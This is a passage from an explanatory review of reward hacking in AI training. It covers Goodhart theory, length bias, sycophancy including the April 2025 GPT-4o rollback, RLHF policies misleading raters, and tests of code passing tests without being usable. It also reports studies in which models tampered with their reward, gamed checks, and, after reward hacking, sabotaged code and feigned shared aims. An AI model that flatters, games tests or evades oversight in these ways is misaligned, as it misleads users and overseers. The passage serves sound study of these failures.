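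Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 situations. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of about 30,400 cases, and most of the falls were small. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the environment.

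One heading in the paper describes the fall as "pervasive", which overstates a result found in about one case in five. The rate also depends on how the researchers chose the rewards. They drew the true rewards at random and made proxies by blending each with another random reward, so the 19.3 per cent figure should not be used as an estimate for reward models trained on human choices. The explanation assumes a finite environment and training that roughly follows the steepest route. The stopping rule also requires a reliable upper limit on the angle, which developers may struggle to provide if they cannot measure the goal.

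### Rare outputs with enormous errors

Developers often rely on a KL penalty, which discourages a policy from moving far from its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small KL divergence from that starting point guarantees little. They write the score as the true quality of an output plus an error, and ask how often very large errors occur. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if large ones become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve, as in a power law. Otherwise they are *light-tailed*, as in a bell curve.

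With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach any average score at almost no KL divergence by producing rare, extremely overrated outputs and otherwise behaving as before. In this invented example, the starting policy produces an error above t with probability 1/t³, and the new policy does so with probability 10/t. The last column gives the largest rise in average error that the same KL divergence allows if errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

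| t | Share of outputs with an error above t | KL divergence | Rise in average score | Largest rise with bell-curve errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 15 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 15 | 0.20 |

The rise in the score stays at 15 because the overrated outputs become rarer at the same rate as their errors grow. In the last row, 999 outputs in 1,000 come from the starting policy's usual range, so average quality has barely changed. The "catastrophe" in the title is that the score rises sharply while quality ends up no better than before training. The theorem does not imply that quality gets worse.

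Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality. As the penalty weakens, average quality rises without limit, provided that quality itself is light-tailed and has no upper limit. Independence is essential, as they show with a score that is correct on average at every level of quality and whose errors are light-tailed but occur only on middling outputs. If those errors vary widely enough, the highest scores go to middling outputs with large positive errors, and strong selection brings average quality back to its starting level.

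To find out which case applies, they tested two open reward models, built on language models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set of results from random text was ambiguous. They also searched for texts that the larger model overrated. If a policy produced the best of these texts 1 per cent of the time, it would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only a few hundredths of a point. This is fairly good evidence that these two models did not have the problem, but the researchers could search only a tiny part of the possible texts.

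If reward models are light-tailed, something else must explain why quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the reward model's errors were not independent of quality, and that outputs exploiting them were also worse in themselves. This is plausible, since the length of an evasive answer may both raise its score and make it worse.

The theorem by Kwa and colleagues also shows only that the harmful policies exist, not that training would find them. They think the score and the KL divergence would more likely grow together. A developer can rule the problem out by capping the reward, but a cap causes trouble where huge gains and losses are real, as in share trading.

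### Five axioms and an equilibrium

Kwa and colleagues make harm depend on the kind of error. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim that some reward hacking is inevitable in any AI system trained on an evaluation. They start from five axioms:

- The quality of an output has N parts, with N at least 2.
- The evaluation covers only K of them, with K less than N.
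- The agent puts more effort where the evaluation rewards it.
- The agent has a limited amount of effort.
- If the agent has T tools that can work together, N is at least T + αT(T − 1)/2, where α is the fixed share of pairs of tools that interact.

Wang and Huang say no researcher in the field should deny these premises. From the first four, they conclude that the agent always puts too little effort into the parts the evaluation leaves out. They present this as an application of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI.

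Besides the axioms, the proof of this conclusion needs what Wang and Huang call the Behavioral Regularity Assumption, which fixes how the agent divides its effort. The agent acts as if it gives each unmeasured part the weight (1 − λ)w and each measured part the weight λr + (1 − λ)w. Here w is how much the developer values the part, r is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ is how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the developer's own aims. Each part must also improve only with the effort spent on it. Measured parts get extra weight by assumption, so when effort is limited, it follows almost at once that unmeasured parts get too little of it.

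"Too little" here means less than under the ideal division of effort, not necessarily less than before training. Suppose an agent has ten hours for a task with two equally valuable parts, and the evaluation measures only the first. The value of each part is the square root of the hours spent on it. The ideal split is five hours each, for a total value of 4.47. Before training, the agent spends one hour on the measured part and nine on the other, for a value of 4. If λ is 0.5 and r equals w, the trained agent spends eight hours on the measured part and two on the other, for a value of 4.24. Training has helped, but Wang and Huang would still call the outcome reward hacking. If r is nine times w, the split is 9.9 hours to 0.1 and the value falls to 3.46, less than before training. Their proposition covers both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish a useful reward from a harmful one.

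The more practical part of the paper is an index for each part of quality,

λr/w + 1 − λ.

The part with the highest index gets too much effort, and the part with the lowest gets too little. Wang and Huang put the dividing line at an index of 1, but this does not hold in their own model. In the ten-hour example with r equal to w, the measured part has an index of exactly 1 and still gets eight hours instead of the ideal five. A developer can estimate r from the reward model before releasing a system, but still needs people to estimate w, and has to estimate λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

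### Does coverage fall towards zero as tools multiply?

Wang and Huang also argue that giving agents more tools makes reward hacking worse without limit. The number of tool pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, while the evaluation budget grows more slowly, so the covered share K/N tends towards zero. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on two assumptions that a developer could reasonably dispute.

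One assumption is that a fixed share of all pairs of tools interact. If each tool instead works with only ten others, however many tools there are, the number of interacting pairs grows in proportion to the number of tools. An evaluation budget that grows at the same rate can then cover a constant share of those pairs. The other assumption is that checking each part of quality takes up at least a fixed amount of the budget. But a single test of the finished result may catch mistakes in many combinations of tools at once.

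Wang and Huang anticipate the second objection and reply that a single overall score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, so the score controls almost nothing. They confuse the number of scores an evaluation produces with the number of parts of quality that affect those scores. In their own model, the developer's aim is a single weighted sum. If one score equalled that sum, the agent would divide its effort ideally. The division of effort depends on whether the score gives each part the right weight, as in Baker's account of the angle between pay and value.

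Even if coverage does fall to zero, harm need not grow. Wang and Huang say harm grows because distortion always increases as coverage falls. They cite their first proposition for this, but it contains no such result, and their model gives a counterexample. The table assumes that every pair of tools interacts, that the developer can run five checks per tool, and that all parts are equally valuable. As before, value is the square root of effort and r equals w. The last two columns give the share of the best possible value that is lost, calculated from Wang and Huang's formulas.

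| Tools | Parts of quality | Parts covered | Coverage | Value lost if λ = 0.5 | Value lost if λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 91% | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 500 | 9.9% | 3.5% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 5,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 50,005,000 | 50,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 67% |

In both columns the loss rises and then falls. When the evaluation covers almost nothing, the agent's concern for the developer's aims, however slight, guides nearly all of its effort. The size of the loss depends much more on λ. An agent that cares almost only about its score can waste most of the possible value, which supports Wang and Huang's concern about agents with many tools, though not their proof. An agent with λ at exactly 1 has no concern for the unmeasured parts and would neglect them entirely, but this case lies outside their model.

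The paper also proposes an experiment that could partly test its argument. If the argument is right, the same model should do worse on unmeasured parts of its work when it has more tools. The paper further conjectures, with only partial analysis, that a sufficiently capable agent will start to degrade the evaluation itself and that this could make more capable agents less useful.

### Before the long run

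The theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and of Neth describe where an optimiser ends up, but not how long it takes or what happens on the way. From (3, 3) in Neth's main example, the route in the table first raises the true value to 6.58, while a straight line to the same final state lowers it from the first step. From (2, 2), a straight line raises the true value slowly from 4 to 4.25, but a route that first raises x to 4 while y stays at 2 takes it up to 6 and then back down. The proxy rises throughout on all four routes, so an early check of the true value could suggest success or failure without showing the final result.

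To learn more about the early stages, theorists have to assume something about the route. In Karwowski and colleagues' account, the true reward rises at first if training starts away from the sides of the shape and the angle is below 90 degrees. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, for a machine that wastes no resources, small improvements in the proxy also improve the true value if the proxy counts the features that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Once other features matter more, the person has to change the proxy. At x = 4 and y = 2 in Neth's example, a little of the resource adds about four times as much value when it goes to y as when it goes to x, so the person should start rewarding y.

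Neth objects that this requires someone to measure y, and people often choose a proxy because they can't measure everything that matters. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping when the true value begins to fall. That requires only knowing whether things are getting better or worse, but even this can be hard to tell when the effects arrive late or have other causes. In the Texas schools that moved low-scoring pupils into special education, ratings benefited immediately, but the pupils' lower earnings showed up only in adulthood.

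## What human approval leaves out: length, agreement and persuasiveness, 2022 to 2026

People who compare two answers from an AI system often cannot check everything in them, because they may have only a few minutes and know little about the subject. They can still see that one answer is longer, agrees with the person who asked, or sounds convincing. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward these features along with real quality, and a policy trained on its scores then produces more of them. The evidence for this is strongest for length and most disputed for persuasiveness.

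### Longer answers

Stiennon and colleagues found that length explained part of their policies' success with summaries. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies on three sets of comparisons. In the first, people had picked the better answers to general questions. In the second, website upvotes ranked the answers to technical questions. In the third, a language model had written deliberately better and worse replies for conversations.

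They sorted the answers into bands of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and compared scores before and after training within each band, to separate the effect of length from other improvements. Suppose every short answer scores 0 and every long one scores 1. A policy that goes from 20 per cent long answers to 80 per cent raises its average score from 0.2 to 0.8, but the scores within each band do not change.

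| Task | Average length before training (tokens) | Average length after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Technical questions | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| Conversation | 59 | 94 | 27% |

Technical answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy could gain less by lengthening them. The 2 per cent figure is rough, because few answers to general questions had similar lengths before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, the figure was 15 per cent.

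Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded only length, giving the most to answers of a chosen length. Language models used in place of human judges chose the resulting answers over the starting policy's 56 per cent of the time on general questions, compared with 58 per cent for a policy trained with the reward model. The figures were 59 and 58 per cent for technical questions, and 64 and 63 per cent for conversation.

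The judges did not prefer every longer answer. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the starting policy, it won only 48 per cent of the time on general questions, although these answers were longer than those of the policy trained on length. They suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the trained policy had to write more descriptively to reach the target length. The judges may also have favoured length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

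The reward models were the main source of the bias towards longer answers. On general questions, their scores correlated with length at 0.72, although the human choices favoured longer answers only slightly. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data by length, the reward model's accuracy in predicting those choices fell from 61.5 per cent to 52.6 per cent, little better than guessing. Another change to the training halved the correlation without reducing accuracy.

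More recent reward models do not all favour long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models could pick correct solutions to maths problems over incorrect ones. A model built on DeBERTa, an older type of network, picked the correct solution 84 per cent of the time when it was verbose and 50 per cent when it was concise. After a correction for length, both figures were about 46 per cent, which suggests that the model had relied on length and could barely recognise a correct solution. Four models built on newer networks did better with concise solutions. One from the Allen Institute for AI picked the correct solution 81 per cent of the time when it was concise but only 56 per cent when it was verbose. These were school maths problems, where a short solution is often enough, so the preference for concise solutions may not extend to other questions.

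Visible features other than length can also raise a score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold type. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting a single bias shifts the optimisation pressure to other biases.

Training with a reward model does not always make answers longer. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) scores an answer by how accurately a language model can reconstruct the original instruction from it. Off-topic padding lowers the score because it leads the model to reconstruct a different instruction. Policies trained this way did better on questions with checkable answers, and their answers did not get noticeably longer.

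### Agreement with the user

An assistant is *sycophantic* when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues showed that models trained on human approval tended to echo the views of users who had described their politics or philosophy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found similar behaviour in five assistants on more ordinary tasks (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when a user questioned its answers. Assistants also praised an argument more if the user claimed to have written it.

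To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train assistants. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that raters would choose an answer when the other features were equal. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of the raters' choice, but raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

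A preference this small can still have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that if a policy's original answers that agree with users' false beliefs score higher on average than those that correct them, light training makes the policy more sycophantic. In an invented example, a policy agrees with a user's false claim 20 per cent of the time and corrects it otherwise. If 60 raters in 100 prefer the agreeing answer, the reward model scores it about 0.4 points higher. The table uses the formula from the earlier three-answer example, where a smaller β means more optimisation pressure.

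| β | Policy agrees if 60% of raters prefer agreement | Policy agrees if 60% prefer correction |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 0.4% |

Training exaggerates whichever preference the raters have, but the result also depends on the starting policy. If that policy agreed with the false claim in only 1 of 1,000 answers, the share of answers agreeing with it would reach just 5 per cent at a β of 0.1, even with raters who prefer agreement.

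Shapira and colleagues also measured how often public reward models favour agreement. They took many questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and for each one generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

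This fits the mixed results Sharma and colleagues had reported for the reward model used to train Claude 2. Best-of-n sampling with that reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy gave more biased feedback and repeated more of users' mistakes. The policy was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so approval ratings were probably not the only cause.

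*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), the newest audit of human choices, separates warranted agreement from agreement with claims that an assistant should challenge. In the same Anthropic collection, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent; the two were equally agreeable in the rest. The gap was 8.6 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on models' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right, which makes raters look less responsible for unwarranted agreement.

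That weakens the explanation that people simply like flattery. But on Chatbot Arena the gap was 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, whereas Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answers to such claims. The result therefore depends heavily on the raters and questions. A small average gap is also only partly reassuring, because training can exaggerate even a slight preference on a particular kind of question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a policy on these comparisons, so they could not measure that effect.

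One experiment tested whether rewarding admirable qualities encourages inappropriate agreement, using a language model as the judge. Another model wrote marking instructions for 20 such qualities that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as empathy. The instructions for supportiveness penalised answers that challenged the user's position. After training, policies rewarded for these qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for policies rewarded for the opposite qualities. The effect is modest, and randomly chosen qualities increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

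Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 current assistants and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.2 to 48 per cent. Placing a one-paragraph description of the user just before the question raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The questions were artificial and designed to invite agreement, so these are not rates for everyday use. Still, the lowest figures show that developers can build assistants that seldom give in to such questions.

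### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The company had rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

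OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much weight on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail a few days later. The model's reward combined several signals, including whether answers were correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

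Thumbs-up ratings could be especially prone to this problem because the person rating the answer is also the one who asked. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent people, since a user who believes something false is likely to mark down a correction. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the new signal from the effects of the other changes.

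Before release, offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the favorable results and the expert testers' impressions, and it released the update.

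The trial with users was a poor audit measure because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the reward. If flattery earned approval during training, it would also earn it in the trial. Texas would likewise have learned little about score inflation by comparing its state test results with more results from the same test. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were a different kind of evidence.

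OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

### Convincing wrong answers

An assistant can also win approval for a wrong answer by arguing well. Sharma and colleagues compared replies to 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the false reply scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, even though the raters were not the users who held them.

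In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes this worse. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and another wrote programs. The researchers had the correct answers to the questions and extensive tests for the programs, so they could compare people's approval with correctness.

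The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model made for the task and once with a general one based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated their human raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

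| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only tasks that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so easier tasks cannot explain the difference. The raters used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before, so reduced effort does not explain it either.

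The raters' comments suggest how the policies misled them. Both versions of the question-answering policy invented evidence, but the trained one made it more believable and stopped contradicting itself. The programming policy wrote code that was harder to read, so raters relied more on their own simple tests, which its incorrect programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the policies became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often.

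This result is now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that rewarding approval gives a policy an incentive to mislead.

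The raters did make these mistakes when they judged those policies. It is unclear whether ordinary training produces such policies, and a failed replication of one experiment is a good reason not to assume it does. Even without the bugs, the programming experiment would have been an extreme case, because most developers would require much more than passing two simple tests. Until someone repeats all three experiments with corrected code, the table is better evidence that people can be misled in this way than of how often training causes it.

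### The comparison with coaching for a test

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares this kind of behaviour to teaching to the test. The comparison works well for features a grader can see. Texas schools coached pupils on the usual wording and diagrams of test questions, and a policy trained on approval similarly learns what good answers usually look like. Longer answers are often more complete, just as pupils who recognise a type of question often understand it. But a feature becomes a poor guide to quality when it is easier to produce than the quality itself. Wang and colleagues call such traits "survivor features" because they still affect the score after the reward model has reduced an answer to one number.

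But a teacher who coaches pupils knows there will be a test and has usually seen earlier versions of it, whereas a policy, like the boat-racing program, may have no information that it is being graded.

A model can flatter without knowing that it is in training, but it needs that knowledge to consider tampering with its reward. Anthropic trained models on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, starting with political flattery, and then gave them a chance to edit the code that set their reward. To make deliberate tampering possible, the researchers told the models that they were in training. The models altered their reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model not trained on the earlier tasks never tried to in 100,000. These figures are weak evidence about ordinary training because Anthropic designed the tasks to reward dishonesty.

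The comparison also fails because an answer can influence the person who grades it. Coaching pupils does not make a machine mark their multiple-choice tests less accurately, but a persuasive argument may make a rater worse at judging whether it is true. A new rater will not help if the same argument persuades her too. The national assessment could expose score inflation in Texas because coaching for the state test did little to raise pupils' scores on a different one. A comparable check on persuasive answers needs a standard that persuasion cannot affect, such as a known right answer.

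## Rewards checked by machine: exact answers and software tests, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, AI laboratories increasingly trained language models on *automatically checked rewards*, which a program computes and which are typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with a stored correct one, so persuasive writing has no effect on the reward. In programming, it runs the model's code against a set of tests.

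### DeepSeek's reasons

In September 2024, OpenAI announced a model trained in this general way but published few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek published much more a few months later. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning with no earlier training on worked examples of reasoning. It received one reward for a correct answer or for code that passed its tests, and another for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format.

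Guo and colleagues said they did not use a reward model because a policy might learn to exploit it during long training, retraining it would take extra computing power, and it would complicate the process. The first reason is consistent with experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which heavy training against a reward model eventually lowered quality.

R1-Zero solved 15.6 per cent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition at the first attempt before training and 71.0 per cent after it. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. The model may have seen some of the problems in the text it first learned from, but the starting version that scored 15.6 per cent had learned from the same text. Most of the gain is therefore probably a real improvement at solving such problems.

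DeepSeek still needed reward models for the finished assistant, R1, because no program can check whether a conversation was helpful. According to the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, the company used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use seemed to lead to reward hacking.

### What a correct answer leaves out

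An answer check is objective, but it ignores everything before the final answer. As Wang and colleagues point out, careful deduction therefore earns no more reward than a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

Training may even favour the worse method. Suppose a policy can solve a type of problem in two ways. It can write a full derivation, but it makes slips and gets the right answer 60 per cent of the time. Or it can try a few small cases and assume that the pattern continues, which is right 70 per cent of the time. The reward favours the second method, but a student who wants to learn why the answer is true would be better off with the first.

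R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages. The original reward did not depend on the language used, so any mixture that helped the model reach the answer, or did not hinder it, could remain after training. Guo and colleagues added a reward for the share of words in the intended language to reduce the mixing. This slightly lowered the model's performance, which they accepted because people found the result easier to read.

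### Code that passes its tests

Software tests check whether a program does certain things correctly, but usually not whether another programmer can understand it, whether it follows the project's conventions, or whether it will be easy to change later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has compared test results with the judgement of the people who would have to maintain the code.

METR's first comparison, in August 2025, covered 18 tasks from open-source projects. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38 per cent of them, but none of the code METR reviewed was ready to use. In a larger version, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, March 2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI systems. The maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project's code, would have rejected roughly half of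 those that passed the tests.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only about two-thirds of these, and METR adjusted the AI results accordingly. Unlike human contributors, the AI systems could not revise their work after criticism, so some of their rejected changes might have needed only a little more work.

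Developers can still learn a lot from the tests about whether the code is useful, but those who count only passes will overestimate how much usable work the system produces.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

An ordinary answer check gives no credit for admitting uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason language models state falsehoods with confidence. Their paper is mainly about benchmarks, nearly all of which gave no credit for "I don't know", but the same incentive to guess exists when a program's right-or-wrong marks serve as the training reward.

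If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a model with a 30 per cent chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by admitting it does not know. Teachers in Kenya similarly advised their pupils never to leave a question blank in multiple-choice exams.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model how many. With a deduction of k, an answer that has probability p of being right is worth

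p − k(1 − p),

which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). The table applies this to the model with a 30 per cent chance.

| Points deducted for a wrong answer | Confidence needed before answering pays | Expected score from guessing | Expected score from "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0.07 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | 0 |

When OpenAI announced the paper, it compared two of its models on a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined 52 per cent. If only right answers earn points, the older model does slightly better. If each error also loses a point, the older model scores −0.51 per question and the newer one −0.04.

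The deduction gives a model a reason to hold back when it is unsure, but the model also needs a good estimate of its chances of being right. A reward for sounding honest can also fail. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheatBench*, a set of tests for cheating by AI systems, that Anthropic rolled back a training run after its models learned, among other things, to game an honesty reward with excessive disclaimers.

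### A legal model that stopped answering

A program can also compute a reward without checking any answer. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately used such a reward to train a language model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted citations, legal terms and words, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 respectively, and did not depend on whether the model answered correctly or at all.

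They tested the model on 320 questions that it had not seen in training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, among all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, among those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average number of citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The model had not obviously become worse at law. It was right more often when it answered, but it gave only about 35 answers. On a smaller set of questions, its accuracy fell from 54.2 per cent to 20 per cent (one right answer in five). Either change could be due to chance.

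Sahoo and Shenk call the result strategic abstention, which implies that the model learned it was safer not to commit to an answer. Their training records suggest instead that the length limit cut the answer off. The model could write at most 256 tokens and had to put its answer last, but the reward kept favoring more words than would fit. By the end of training, the average response was exactly 256 tokens long. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot separate these two explanations without testing the trained model under a longer limit.

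The paper also offers a proof that never answering is the best response to such a reward. The proof assumes that a response can contain as many citations, legal terms and words whether or not it ends with an answer. It therefore shows that a long essay earns the same reward with or without a final "yes", and that either version earns more than a short answer. Under the length limit, answering lowered the reward, because the answer took up space that could have earned points for length.

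How bad the outcome looks depends on how the answers are marked. If each wrong answer loses a point, the average score falls only from 0.10 to 0.03, because the model was little better than chance before training and so loses almost nothing by not answering. A client who asked whether a contract clause was valid would probably care more about the missing answers. A correctly formatted citation would not reassure the client either. Every case name that Sahoo and Shenk extracted from the trained model's responses on the smaller set passed a check of its form, but only a search of a case database can show whether the case exists.

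### When a successful cheat earns the reward

The legal model exploited a reward that its makers had designed to be bad. An answer check or a test suite is a much better reward, but a model may still satisfy it without doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that the newest models were doing this in increasingly sophisticated ways on programming and research tasks, although METR had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on.

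The method that DeepSeek used, and Sahoo and Shenk after it, helps to explain why training can spread such behaviour. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the procedure compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

adjustment = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Attempts with a positive adjustment become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all attempts fail, nothing changes. Suppose that on a very hard task, seven honest attempts fail and an eighth passes by exploiting a flaw in the check. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the exploit gets an adjustment of +2.65 and each honest attempt gets −0.38. On an easy task where six honest attempts and one exploit pass and one attempt fails, the exploit gets +0.38, the same as each honest success. A rare exploit is therefore reinforced seven times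 as strongly on the hard task as on the easy one, and honest attempts at the hard task become less likely.

Tests of finished models support this. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models on varied tasks and found that all of them exploited flaws in how the tasks were specified, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate of exploitation.

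### Wider misbehaviour after training

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) tested whether the effects of these exploits stay within the task. If they did, developers could treat the exploits as a nuisance to fix one by one. Anthropic's earlier study of reward tampering used artificial tasks, but this one used real coding tasks from the company's own training, selected because a model could cheat on them.

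The researchers first gave a pretrained model general knowledge of ways to cheat, through extra training documents or its instructions. They then trained it on the coding tasks and ran six tests of harmful behaviour during training. Once the model cheated successfully in more than 2 per cent of its attempts, its results on all six tests began to worsen. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers had it work on their own project's code, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases.

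In a comparison run on the same tasks, a penalty discouraged cheating, and the other misbehaviour did not increase. So the likely cause of the misbehaviour was successful cheating, not the coding tasks or the documents about cheating. After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked with tools.

The most surprising result came from changing one line of the training instructions to present exploiting the check as acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of attempts, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers' explanation is that a model reinforced for breaking rules becomes more likely to break others, whereas a model reinforced for something its instructions allow does not learn to associate success with wrongdoing. This fits the results well, though the change did not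 make the reward a better proxy, and the code was as useless as before.

The study shows what can happen when cheating becomes common in training. It does not estimate how often this happens by accident, because the researchers told the model how to cheat and chose tasks vulnerable to cheating.

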